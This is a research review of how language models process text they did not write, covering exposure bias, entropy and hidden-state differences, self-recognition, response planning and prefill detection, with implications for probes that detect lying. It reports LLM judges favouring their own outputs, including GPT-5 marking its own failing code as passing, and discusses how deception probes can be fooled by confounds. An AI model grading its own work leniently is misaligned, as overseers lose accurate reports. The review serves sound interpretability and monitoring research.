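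These figures are orders of magnitude at best, because the theorem allows for the spread in the logarithm of the weights. When two sources are close at every step, the variance of this logarithm is about twice the divergence. At 10 nats, that gives a standard deviation of about 4.5 nats, a factor of almost 90 in either direction. The number of samples needed still grows exponentially with length. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a general formula for repeated coin flips in which the target and the sampler have different chances of heads. With the numbers from the table, 0.9 for the target and 0.5 for the sampler, the divergence is 0.368 nats per flip, so 20 flips need about 1,600 samples and 200 flips need about $10^{32}$. The older rule, based on the variance of the estimate, would require around 20,000 samples for 20 flips.

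With too few samples, the estimate can look stable and still be wrong, because the responses that would have changed it are missing. One partial check is the effective sample size, which *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) defines as $N/\exp(\mathrm{KL}(\hat{w} \,\|\, u))$, where $\hat{w}$ are the weights scaled to sum to 1 and $u$ gives each of the $N$ samples an equal share. If one response out of a thousand has half the weight and the others split the rest evenly, the effective size is about 63. A low value is a clear warning, but a high value is weaker evidence that the estimate is sound, because it is calculated only from the responses in the dataset and can't account for missing ones.

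External text is more practical for studying rare behaviour. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model tells a certain kind of lie, and has a dataset of such lies from elsewhere. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates a version of the theorem for this situation, in which the relevant divergence runs from $p$ restricted to the rare event to $q$. The dataset has to cover the lies the model would tell, but it doesn't have to resemble the model's usual output. If the model lies once in a thousand responses, collecting each lie from the model itself takes about a thousand samples, which corresponds to 6.9 nats. An external source within 6.9 nats of the model's own lies would need fewer samples.

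All of this assumes that the researcher knows $q$, which nobody does for human text. If another open model wrote the response, a second forced pass through that model gives the probability, provided the original context and decoding settings are on record. A closed model's text usually comes without the context or the settings. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, propose a per-token ratio for training. Weighting each token separately in this way avoids the long product of ratios, but each ratio corrects only the choice of its own token. The text before that token still comes from $q$, and the hidden state depends on all of it.

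### Exposure bias in recurrent networks

Researchers first encountered this shift as a training problem, because a language model learned to predict the next word of human text but then had to continue its own. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warned that errors could accumulate quickly along the generated sequence. They proposed starting training with the true previous words and gradually replacing more of them with the network's own. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) calls the problem "exposure bias" and points out a flaw in this kind of solution. If the correct sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is still the fifth word of the original, so the model learns to write "walk" twice.

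In *Professor Forcing*, Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) trained a second network to tell from a recurrent network's hidden states whether it was processing training data (forced mode) or its own samples (free-running mode), and trained the recurrent network to make the two indistinguishable. They plotted the states of a model of vocal sounds with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional vectors on a plane so that near neighbours stay together. With ordinary training, the forced and free-running states lay in clearly separate regions 500 steps into the sequence. With Professor Forcing, the regions largely overlapped. Over thirty plots for each method, the mean distance between the centres of the two groups fell from 3,000 to 1,800, and the mean distance between states in the two modes fell from 22.8 to 16.4. The distances between centres deserve little weight, because t-SNE does not preserve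 distances between separate clusters.

*State-Reification Networks* (Lamb, Binas and colleagues, 2019) later measured the difference numerically instead of relying on a plot. The experiment used a one-layer recurrent network trained to write Wikipedia text character by character, and a denoising autoencoder, a small network that learns to restore hidden states after noise is added to them. Because the autoencoder learns from states on real text, it reconstructs unfamiliar states less well. When the recurrent network ran on its own samples, the reconstruction error was 103% of its level under teacher forcing after 50 steps, 112% after 180 and 134% after 300, so the states moved steadily away from those of the training text.

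In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether this drift ruins the output by changing the text that a model had to continue. If exposure bias were serious, a model should write much better after a passage of real Wikipedia text than after a passage of its own. The real passages improved the automatic scores by only around 1% or less, and the gap did not widen as the passages grew from 20 to 60 words, or in further trials with 80 and 100. Human raters found a difference of about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency with the preceding text. Shuffling the words of the real passages lowered a standard measure of word overlap by 6% to 10%, but the loss shrank as the model continued writing, an effect He and colleagues call self-recovery.

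The two findings are compatible. He and colleagues tested passages long enough for the drift to appear, since three hundred characters make only about fifty English words, and they got similar results from a recurrent network and a transformer. The studies differ mainly in what they measured. A network's hidden states can move into a new region while its sentences remain about as good as before, so stable output is weak evidence that the hidden states are stable. He and colleagues also concede that a model that ignored all earlier words would easily pass their tests.

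Training with teacher forcing minimises the divergence from the data distribution to the model's own. If training succeeded perfectly, the two distributions, $p$ and $q$, would be identical and there would be no exposure bias. The shift exists because real models don't match their training data, and chat models are then deliberately trained further away from it.

### What carries over to current transformers

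A recurrent network's state depends only on its weights and the tokens it has received. In both experiments on hidden states, replaying the network's own samples would therefore have reproduced the free-running states. The states fell in separate regions because the text differed, not because of an internal condition that only generation could produce. The same reasoning applies directly to transformers, whose states also depend only on their weights and the tokens received.

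The size of the drift in recurrent networks doesn't carry over to transformers. A recurrent network stores the entire past in one fixed-size vector and builds each new state from the last, so a disturbance can pass from step to step. A transformer can attend directly to the prompt, however odd the text in between, but it can also attend to an earlier error for as long as the error remains in the context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes models that do worse on long tasks after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when the context contained only the most recent turns, but this fix works only where old turns don't matter. Asking models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. A model that recovers from errors in Wikipedia prose may therefore not recover in a task where every step builds on the last.

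If a student model differs from its teacher by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation at each step, on average over the teacher's text, then their distributions over sequences of $L$ steps differ by at most $L\epsilon$. This is because one can replace the teacher with the student one step at a time, and each replacement adds at most $\epsilon$. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) instead gives a worst-case divergence of order $L^2\epsilon$ between whole sequences. That quadratic rate is correct for a loss summed over all steps, since an early mistake can increase the loss at every later step, but it is too high for the distance between the two distributions.

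*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured this separation in coding agents. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two student models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on Claude's transcripts. Each model attempted ten programming problems fifty times. A separate embedding model converted the history at every turn into a vector, and Lauffer and colleagues computed the distance between the students' vectors and Claude's. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising, while random subsets of Claude's own attempts stayed close to each other. Training on Claude's transcripts therefore did not make the students' long transcripts resemble Claude's. The vectors represent text, including tool output, so the distances show how $p$ and $q$ separate but not what happens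 to either model's hidden states.

In the early experiments, the forced text was familiar to the network, which had trained on it, while the network's own samples were unfamiliar. Shen and colleagues still describe fine-tuning this way. They argue that a model that drifts from its training text will inevitably degenerate into hallucination, but they offer no measurement, and the recovery from shuffled passages is evidence against "inevitably". Which text is more familiar has probably reversed for many current models, because they also train on their own generations through reinforcement learning. For such a model, an answer from another source placed in its own turn may well be the more unusual input.

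This problem also arises in distillation when a teacher model grades a student's text token by token, because the teacher is processing external text by teacher forcing. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) describes a trade-off between text that is relevant to the student and text on which the teacher is reliable. The teacher's judgements become less reliable as the student's text becomes less like what the teacher would write.

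## Do hidden states change when the text is not the model's own?

A transformer computes its next-token distribution from the hidden state in its last layer. If that distribution has a different entropy on external text, the hidden state must differ too. Such differences are measurable in large chat models. Their cause is less certain because a model also gives its own text high probability, so authorship and likelihood usually change together.

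### Entropy on own and external answers

Asvin G. and Lindsey ran their reading test, which uses twenty open-ended questions, on five instruction-tuned models. Each model read the answers of all five, and its output entropy was lowest on its own answers.

The entropy gap was near zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models of about 70 billion. The exponential of the entropy is the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty, so when another model had written the answer, a large model had the equivalent of roughly 11% to 49% more options at each step.

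The paper's abstract instead reports that entropy is three to four times lower on-policy than off-policy across model families and sizes. The two descriptions can agree for large models, since entropies of 0.1 and 0.35 nats differ by 0.25 nats and by a factor of 3.5. The near-zero gap in the smallest models is hard to reconcile with such a factor, so the abstract's summary probably doesn't apply to them.

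The drop in entropy was concentrated in the assistant's turn, grew when the model was processing its own earlier outputs, and was stronger under the default Assistant persona than under a character set by the system prompt. Pasting a response into the user's message therefore doesn't create the same condition as forcing it in the assistant's turn.

Base models, which have had no chat training, showed no such recognition. To find out when it appears, Asvin G. and Lindsey compared training stages of OLMo-3, an open model family with published intermediate checkpoints. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, were enough to produce some of the effect. This is surprising because both methods are off-policy, so the model doesn't practise continuing its own text. One explanation they offer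 is a cascade in which training makes the model more confident on text in the assistant's format, so more of its own tokens are unsurprising, which lowers its entropy further. They also suggest that DPO may extend the effect beyond the assistant's turn, but they consider their account of training incomplete.

### Comparing hidden states at equal surprise

Entropy summarises the output in one number and gives little information about how the hidden states differ, so Asvin G. and Lindsey looked at how Llama-3.1-70B represents surprise and entropy internally. They recorded hidden states in three conditions: the base model on web text, the instruct model on the same web text (which they counted as off-policy), and the instruct model on assistant turns generated in chat format (which they counted as on-policy).

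They then sorted the states by a quantity such as the surprise of the token just read, divided them into bins, and averaged the states in each bin to get a centroid. If a layer represents surprise, its centroids should move steadily through activation space as surprise rises. The centroids formed an ordered curve for each of the eight quantities tested, which included the entropy of the coming prediction, the surprise of the previous token, and running averages.

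Two curves can differ in direction or in shape. To compare directions, Asvin G. and Lindsey took the cosine between centroids at matching values, after subtracting the mean of each set. To compare shapes, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which asks whether bins that are close together in one set are also close together in the other. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the centred centroids, then $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ hold the similarities between every pair of bins, and linear CKA is

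$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

Rotating a set of centroids leaves CKA unchanged. Suppose four centroids lie at −3, −1, 1 and 3 along one axis, and another four lie at the same values along a perpendicular axis. The cosine between each matched pair is 0, but CKA is 1.

| Comparison at layer 21 | Cosine at matching values | CKA |
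|---|---|---|
| Base and instruct model, both on web text | 0.33 to 0.74, except 0.07 for the entropy before the incoming token | Low only for that same quantity (0.19) |
| Base model on web text, instruct model on its own chat turns | −0.06 to −0.38 | At least 0.79 for six quantities; 0.16 for the entropy before the incoming token and 0.23 for the surprise of the previous token |

Chat training left most of the directions roughly unchanged on web text, but on the model's own chat turns the directions were very different, although most of the shapes looked similar. The paper's main text and appendix give different CKA values. The table uses those from the appendix, which compares one quantity at a time, at one of the model's 80 layers. The main text also describes the on-policy curves as nearly orthogonal to the others. That description is about direction, which CKA does not measure, and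 it fits a cosine of −0.06 (93 degrees) better than one of −0.38 (112 degrees).

The high CKA values are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that rise steadily will have a high CKA. In the example, CKA would still be 0.80 if the second set of centroids were spaced very differently, at −2, −1.5, −0.5 and 4. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, 2024) also shows that uncorrected CKA is high even for pairs of random matrices when there are few samples and many dimensions. Two unrelated sets of twenty random points in Llama's 8,192 dimensions would have an uncorrected CKA above 0.99.

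Real centroids are far from random, and values as low as 0.16 show that the measure did not saturate here, so the low values are more informative than the high ones. Scores can also be too low. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds that a popular corrected version of the measure can give very low scores to perfectly aligned representations when both inputs and neurons are only sampled. That problem is smaller in a language model, where a researcher can record every dimension.

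The change of direction is hard to interpret because web text and assistant turns differ in more than who wrote them. For example, the bins for coming entropy on chat text ended at 0.93 nats, well below the median for web text. Asvin G. and Lindsey therefore added a control that kept the instruct model and the chat format fixed but swapped in another model's assistant turns, which is the comparison closest to ordinary teacher forcing. The cosines in the table come from a much larger change, so they shouldn't be used to estimate how far an external chat response moves the states.

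### How one unlikely token changes the next prediction

If a model has just read a token it did not expect, does it become less certain about what follows? Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this by holding a context fixed and changing only its last token. The model first gave a distribution with entropy $H$. They appended a token from a chosen rank in that distribution, computed its surprise $S$, and measured the entropy $H'$ of the next distribution. They repeated this for twenty ranks, from the most probable token to unlikely but sensible ones, and fitted a line:

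$$\frac{H'-H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta.$$

Multiplying by $H$ and rearranging gives $H' \approx (1-a+\beta)H + aS$. When $\beta$ is zero, the next entropy is a weighted average of the last entropy and the latest token's surprise, so entropy behaves like a running average of recent surprise. With an illustrative value of $a = 0.2$, a token with 3 nats of surprise would raise an entropy of 1 nat to 1.4. The formula also explains why the base model's entropy stayed flat when it sampled at temperature 1 and fell at lower temperatures, where surprise is usually below entropy.

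The sensitivity $a$ was similar for the instruct model in chat and for both the instruct and base models on web text. The intercept $\beta$ was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in chat, where entropy fell even when the new token was exactly as surprising as expected.

That intercept may partly reflect where the appended token falls. The web contexts were passages of running text, while all twenty chat contexts ended at the last token of the prompt, so the appended token was always the first of the answer. Entropy may fall sharply there because the opening word settles how the answer begins. It can't keep falling by the same proportion for long, or it would soon be close to zero. The fitted slope also calls for caution, because both sides of the equation divide by $H$, so pooling contexts with very different entropies can create some correlation by itself.

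Steering gives causal evidence that does not depend on the fit. Asvin G. and Lindsey moved the hidden states in layers 0 to 39 towards the centroid of a given surprise bin, by half of that centroid's distance from the mean. With the text unchanged, steering towards high surprise raised the output entropy and steering towards low surprise lowered it. The change in entropy roughly equalled the bin's surprise value.

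They also steered towards the centroids for the entropy of the coming prediction, this time in layers 4 to 20 and by 1.5 times the distance. If this representation controlled the output, moving it by one nat should change the output entropy by about one nat. Steering across bins from 0 to 0.93 nats changed the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 nats on web text, with slopes of 0.011 and 0.035.

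A likely reason for the contrast is that surprise is useful for later computation. An unexpected token is evidence that the text is going somewhere the model had not predicted, which makes more continuations plausible. Upcoming entropy, however, can be readable from the states even if no later layer uses that information. Asvin G. and Lindsey do not claim to know how the surprise representation changes the entropy. The two tests also used different layers and strengths, so they could have missed an entropy representation that acts after layer 20.

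Output entropy can also change through other parts of the network. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons", which affect output entropy more than other neurons do when intervened on. They appear to work largely without directly favouring particular tokens. The failed steering test therefore rules out only one possible way of controlling output entropy, in one model.

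The surprise result shows one way that a response the model didn't write changes later hidden states under teacher forcing. Each unlikely word moves the hidden state along the surprise direction, which affects the next prediction. This can happen even if the model has no information about who chose the word.

### Is it recognition of authorship?

A causal transformer receives only tokens, so it can recognize authorship only by inferring it from the text. A model may respond to likely text, whoever wrote it, or it may respond to the text's source even when likelihood is held equal. The reading experiment with five models cannot separate these two responses, because a model's own answers tend to contain fewer surprising tokens than other models' answers, and low surprise is enough to lower the entropy.

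Research on language models as judges supports the likelihood account. When asked which of two answers is better, some models favour their own. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested eight judges on 33,000 conversations, each with answers from two models and a human verdict. For six open models, the study also measured each answer's perplexity, or how improbable the text is under the model. Four of the six favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than the human raters did. After accounting for the difference in perplexity, these four showed about the same preference whether or not one of the answers was their own. Wataoka and his co-authors conclude that models prefer their own answers because those answers are more familiar to them.

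Nobody outside OpenAI could compute GPT-4's perplexities, so the explanation that judges favour familiar, low-perplexity text went untested on the most biased judge. GPT-4 chose its own answer in 94.5% of the cases where humans preferred it, but agreed with humans in only 42.5% of the cases where they preferred the other answer. One open judge, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, favoured low-perplexity answers and gave its own answers lower perplexity. It still slightly underrated its own answers compared with humans, so familiarity can't be the only influence on its verdicts.

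In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether code passed individual unit tests, for which the right answer is known. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about twenty times as likely to mark it as a pass if the code was its own as if it came from an unrelated model. This ratio compares rare errors, because GPT-5 judged 97% of all tests correctly. Pombal and colleagues also find that self-preference is related to a judge's ability to identify its own outputs. That favours authorship as the explanation, unless the judge identifies its outputs by their familiarity.

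### A direction for claiming authorship

Asking a model directly whether it wrote a text gives different results from the judging studies. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct this question about its own and human-written texts from four datasets. Its accuracy on single texts was 57%, 61%, 52% and 66%, significantly above chance on three of the four datasets. The base model stayed near 50% on all four.

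In most of these comparisons, perplexity would have identified the model's own text more accurately than the model did. In one dataset, the model's text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs, yet the difference in perplexity barely predicted which text the model claimed as its own. Across all comparisons, with human and AI writers, the correlations were no higher than 0.16, so the chat model was not simply using perplexity to answer the question.

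To find out what the model did use to recognize its own text, Ackerman and Panickssery took 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a human, for which it had identified both correctly. They averaged the difference in its activations between the two texts at the end of the prompt, and removed components related to merely saying "A", "Yes" or "me". Adding the resulting vector at layers 14 to 16 could make the model claim any text as its own, and subtracting it could make the model deny having written any text. Projecting the vector out at layer 16 reduced claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, with no effect on unrelated questions. Adding the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, and not to the position where the model answers, also changed the model's answer.

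Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a direction that causally affects its claims of authorship, but what the direction represents is less clear. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those at the other end were unpleasant or technical, which roughly matches what chat training encourages and discourages. When all texts were cut to equal length, the model could still distinguish its own writing from human writing, but it largely lost the ability to distinguish it from other chat models' writing. These results fit a direction that represents "written in the style of a chat assistant" at least as well as one that represents "written by me".

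*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) makes the same interpretation more likely for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Under its default persona, the model's probability of claiming authorship was about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own one-sentence news summaries, and similar for summaries written by the base model. The probability was only 0.05 for summaries that the same weights had produced in a pirate persona, but 0.89 for those produced in a librarian persona. The authorship question therefore seems to measure how close a text is to the Assistant's usual voice.

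The same study has the clearest evidence that low surprise alone does not explain such claims. The model's entropy was very low on famous passages, such as lines of Shakespeare, but it almost never claimed to have written them. This makes sense if judging authorship means comparing possible writers. By Bayes' rule, the evidence that the model wrote a text is the text's log-probability under the model's own distribution minus its log-probability under some other writer's. A memorised passage might have a surprisal of 0.1 nats per token under both, so its low surprise is no evidence either way. An ordinary chat answer might have a surprisal of 0.3 nats per token under the model and 1.2 under the alternative, which over 20 tokens gives 18 nats of evidence that the model wrote it.

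Asvin G. proposes that the model does something like this. He had the Assistant judge texts by 22 personas and computed how much higher its entropy was than the persona's own on the same text. The larger this gap, the less often the Assistant claimed the text as its own, with a correlation of −0.81. Comparing the judge's entropy with the author's did not predict claims well when the judge was a distinctive persona, such as a dragon. The dragon's entropy relative to the Assistant's on the same text was a better predictor, whoever had written the text. These are correlations, and he has not identified a circuit that performs the comparison.

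Direct questions are also a poor way to find out what the states contain, because a model's hidden states can differ between sources even when its answers do not distinguish them. Most of the models tested in *Know Thyself?* (2025) fell below a 90% baseline when asked whether they had written a text. None reached 30% on F1, which combines the share of its own texts that a model identifies with the share of its authorship claims that are correct.

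Asvin G. and Lindsey find that output entropy responds to surprise, while the model's explicit verdict on whether someone prefilled its answer depends on information outside the surprise and entropy directions. They suggest that this resolves the apparent conflict between the two accounts. On present evidence, the drop in entropy is mostly a response to likely text in the assistant's turn, and the explicit verdicts seem to depend on style and on a comparison with other possible writers. Neither result shows that the hidden states carry a mark of the model's own authorship beyond these cues.

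It is uncertain how far the entropy results extend. The prompts were short, simple questions, several of the experiments used only Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and all the models were much less capable than frontier models. None of the experiments involved an agent that alternates between writing and reading tool outputs, retrieved documents or files, and nobody has yet measured whether a model's states still separate by source in the same way in that setting.

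### Surprise and authorship as confounds

A probe learns whatever best separates its training examples, and the source of a text is very easy to learn. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) averaged a model's hidden states over each short news summary and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the model's own summaries from human ones. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random summary of one kind above a random summary of the other. Guessing gives 50%.

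| Model | States, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | States, no prompt | Perplexity, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 100% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8% | 97.1% | 98.6% | 52.3% |

With the news article in context, perplexity alone was nearly enough to identify the source of a text, so a probe could succeed by detecting how surprising the text was to the model. Without the article, perplexity was useless or even misleading, but a probe could still identify the source from the hidden states. Matching two sets of texts for average perplexity would therefore not remove all information about who wrote them from the hidden states. The experiment compared model text only with human text. Results from Llama-3-8B-Instruct suggest that a model may have more trouble telling its own text from that of other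 chat models, at least when it has to answer in words.

Two copies of the same model can produce distinguishable text if they are steered differently. Ardoin and colleagues generated text from two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each steered with a different random vector, then passed the texts through an unsteered copy. A small neural network identified the vector from the resulting hidden states with 99.1% accuracy over whole texts and 90.5% on individual tokens, though the researchers saw no obvious sign of the vectors in the wording. If a study takes honest answers from a plain model and deceptive ones from a steered or fine-tuned copy, a probe can therefore separate them by detecting the intervention rather than deception.

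Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect lying, using equal numbers of lies and honest answers. External writers produced 80% of the lies but only 10% of the honest answers, and the model under study produced the rest. A probe that detects only external authorship will classify 80% of the lies and 90% of the honest answers correctly, for an accuracy of 85%. If it is then applied to equal numbers of the model's own lies and honest answers, it labels them all honest, and its accuracy falls to 50%. A held-out test set with the original mixture of sources would not reveal the problem.

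Taking both classes from one external source removes the difference in authorship but can leave a difference in surprise. Suppose an editor makes false statements by changing one word in true ones. If the model gives the original word a probability of 0.99 and the replacement 0.01, their surprises are 0.01 and 4.6 nats, and a probe can separate true from false by surprise alone. Now suppose the same model is mistaken about another fact and writes a wrong word to which it gave a probability of 0.6. The surprise is only 0.5 nats, much closer to that of the true statements than the edited ones, so the probe will probably classify the error as true. It would miss the model's most confident mistakes, which are often the ones a researcher most wants to find.

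## Does an external response carry the plan and intention of a chosen one?

A language model computes hidden states for every token of the prompt before it writes the first word of an answer. These states can contain information about the coming answer, such as its length or topic, and researchers call this information a plan. The causal mask prevents later tokens from changing these states. If the prompt states favour an answer about pizza and a researcher forces the words "Haggis is", they still favour pizza, and every later position can attend to them as well as to the forced words.

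A model's own answers usually agree with its plan, because the model computes the probability of each word from states that include the plan. But suppose a model asked to name a food gives pizza a probability of 0.7 and haggis 0.01. If it samples "haggis", its hidden states are the same as if someone had forced the word. The model's own answers go against the plan in this way about one time in a hundred, while the answers in an external dataset about haggis do so every time. In terms of hidden states, a "chosen" response can therefore only mean one that the earlier states made likely.

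### What the prompt states contain

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes could predict properties of a whole answer from the prompt's hidden states alone. They used four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and the corresponding base models. Each model answered the prompts by greedy decoding, and a fixed rule computed a property of each answer. A probe then learned to predict that property from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

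| Task | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|
| Follow a general instruction | Number of tokens in the answer |
| Solve a maths problem step by step | Number of steps |
| Continue a story with a new animal | Which of four animals appears |
| Explain, then pick one of five options | Which option the model picks |
| Answer a hard multiple-choice question | Whether the answer is right |
| Discuss a statement, then endorse it or express doubt | Whether the verdict fits the facts |

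The state at the end of the prompt produces the first word, so a property that the first word reveals would be trivial to predict. Dong and colleagues therefore discarded stories with the animal in the first two words, and multiple-choice answers that opened with the choice. Their probes were small networks with one hidden layer of 1 to 1,024 units.

The classes were balanced, so guessing would score 25% for the animals, 20% for the five options and 50% for the last two tasks. The probes beat these baselines for both chat and base models. Predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones in chat models and more weakly in base models. Accuracy stopped improving before 128 hidden units. The probes also worked on a second dataset for the same task, though less accurately.

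These results show that probes can predict properties of the answer from the prompt states, but "planning" may be too strong a word for this. A hard maths problem needs many steps whoever solves it, so a probe could predict the number of steps from its difficulty, and likewise the answer's length and correctness. The choice of animal is better evidence of planning, though the opening sentence of a story also makes some animals more likely than others. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the model uses the information their probes find.

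The labels in this experiment come from the model's own answers. If a researcher instead trained a probe on the model's prompt states to predict the length of human-written answers, it might well succeed, because some questions get long answers from everyone. But the probe would be predicting how people answer, so its accuracy would not be evidence of a plan in the model.

Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at later positions, to predict the choice of animal and the correctness of an answer. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as a broad plan, followed by word-by-word writing and then a clearer view of the result. But the late rise could occur without a plan, because by then the text has narrowed down the outcome. The text of an external response would narrow down its writer's outcome in the same way, so a probe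 that succeeds near the end could be detecting that writer's answer.

### Forcing an opening the model would not have written

Asvin G. and Lindsey tested what happens when forced words depart from a plan. Their haggis experiment is one of eight, each comparing a vague prompt with a specific one of the same token length. Others pair "Think of a sport" with a question about hockey, or "Think of a philosopher" with a request to explain Socrates.

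They first checked how consistently the model chooses the same topic for a given prompt. For each vague prompt, they sampled fifty answers at temperature 1 from the instruct model and fifty from the base model. In all eight domains, the instruct model covered fewer topics and chose its most common topic more often. If nearly all answers to a prompt concern the same food, the prompt states must largely determine the choice.

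They then took the opening words of the model's greedy answer to the specific prompt, such as "Hockey is an", and placed them after each of the two prompts. For each combination they sampled ten continuations and averaged the entropy over tokens 6 to 300. The instruct model's entropy was higher after the vague prompt in every domain. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the abstract and the plotted data both support the result given here.) The base model's entropy was lower after the vague prompt.

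The reversal helps to rule out the explanation that a vague prompt raises entropy just by giving less information about the rest of the answer, since that should raise entropy in the base model too. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that the forced topic narrows the base model's wide range of likely continuations, whereas the instruct model's range was already narrow and centered on something else.

It is less clear what exactly the forced words conflict with. Socrates is a plausible choice of philosopher, yet entropy rose in that domain as well. The form of the opening may be the reason. In the sample transcripts that Asvin G. and Lindsey give from a related experiment, the model answers vague requests with phrases like "The concept I've chosen to explain is". "Socrates was a" departs from that pattern even if the model would have picked Socrates. Forcing the model's favourite topic in the same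 form ("Pizza is") would show how much of the rise comes from the topic. Entropy could also rise without a separate comparison between plan and text, because an opening that the model was unlikely to write is surprising, and surprise alone raises later entropy.

### Comparing the answer with earlier states

A second experiment by Asvin G. and Lindsey directly tests for such a comparison. They told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in the system prompt that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response. The model had to answer the question, analyse its answer and end with the verdict "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

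After the model had finished its answer but before the verdict, the researchers replaced the key-value cache entries for the user's tokens with entries computed from the other prompt in the pair. The states on the answer therefore did not change, and only the later analysis and verdict could draw on the new entries.

In five domains, the model reliably detected short prefills after the vague prompt, giving the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. When the researchers patched in the cache entries of the specific prompt, which matched the forced topic, that probability fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements. They also tested the reverse case, in which the model answered the vague prompt freely and correctly reported no prefill. With the specific prompt's entries patched in, it reported one. This worked in all eight domains for at least one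 choice of when to apply the patch, which is a lenient criterion, and in five when they applied it from the first generated token.

They found evidence that the verdict doesn't depend on the surprise and entropy directions by splitting the effect of the patch in two. At each layer, they computed the attention output with the original cache and with the patched cache, and took the difference. Adding back only the part of this difference in those directions left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the rest reproduced the whole effect.

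Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intention at the user's tokens and compares the answer with it when giving a verdict. The patch shows that those positions matter, but the cache entries from "Describe haggis" also record that the user asked about haggis. With these entries in place, any reader could tell that an answer about haggis fits the request and an answer about pizza does not. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the model compares the answer with what it intended to say or with what the user asked for. A cleaner test would patch between two vague prompts that lead the model to different foods without naming either.

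An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* avoids this problem because the user's words never change. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He forced a random word, such as "bread", as the answer, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models typically called it an accident. He then repeated the trial, adding a concept vector for "bread" to the activations on the sentence, before the forced word. This made Claude Opus 4.1 more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes invented a reason for saying it.

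He ran the test on fifty pairs of sentences and words, with several controls. One control injected the vector for a different word to test whether any disturbance would be enough. Injecting the right vector after the forced word, on the tokens of the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. The cache patch did work when applied late, but it altered what the model could retrieve from the user's earlier tokens. Both experiments therefore indicate that the information has to be at positions before the answer.

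Whether the injected vector counts as an intention is still uncertain. Lindsey derives it from activations when the model is about to talk about bread, which supports that interpretation. But the vector could also make the sentence seem related to bread, which would make "bread" a natural word to use. He proposes a circuit that measures how likely the output was, given the earlier activations, which would cover both cases. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other models, and he describes introspective abilities of this kind as highly unreliable.

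Models' own explanations don't settle the matter. Asvin G. and Lindsey print a transcript in which the model correctly detects a prefill and explains that the first sentence is "a bit more poetic" than its usual tone. The system prompt had suggested looking for changes of style, so the model may only be following that suggestion.

A forced response can introduce a mismatch between the model's plan and the text, which is rare in the model's own responses. Later positions have access to both the plan and the words that depart from it, and at least some models can use the difference. A probe trained on such text may learn to detect the mismatch. Asvin G. and Lindsey similarly say that prefilled reasoning leaves the model in an unfamiliar state, even when the reasoning is good.

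### Does the label describe the text, the instruction or the model?

Suppose a researcher forces a model to read "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and labels the hidden states "deceptive". The sentence is false, and the model may well have the right answer in its prompt states, but it hasn't lied, because it never favoured saying "Sydney". On a common definition, a lie requires a false statement, a belief that it is false, and a speaker who produced it. Anyone can check the first from the words, and a researcher can check the second by asking the model the same question in a neutral setting. The third depends on how probable the statement was in that context. A researcher can measure that probability during a forced pass, but forcing the model to read the statement doesn't make it more probable.

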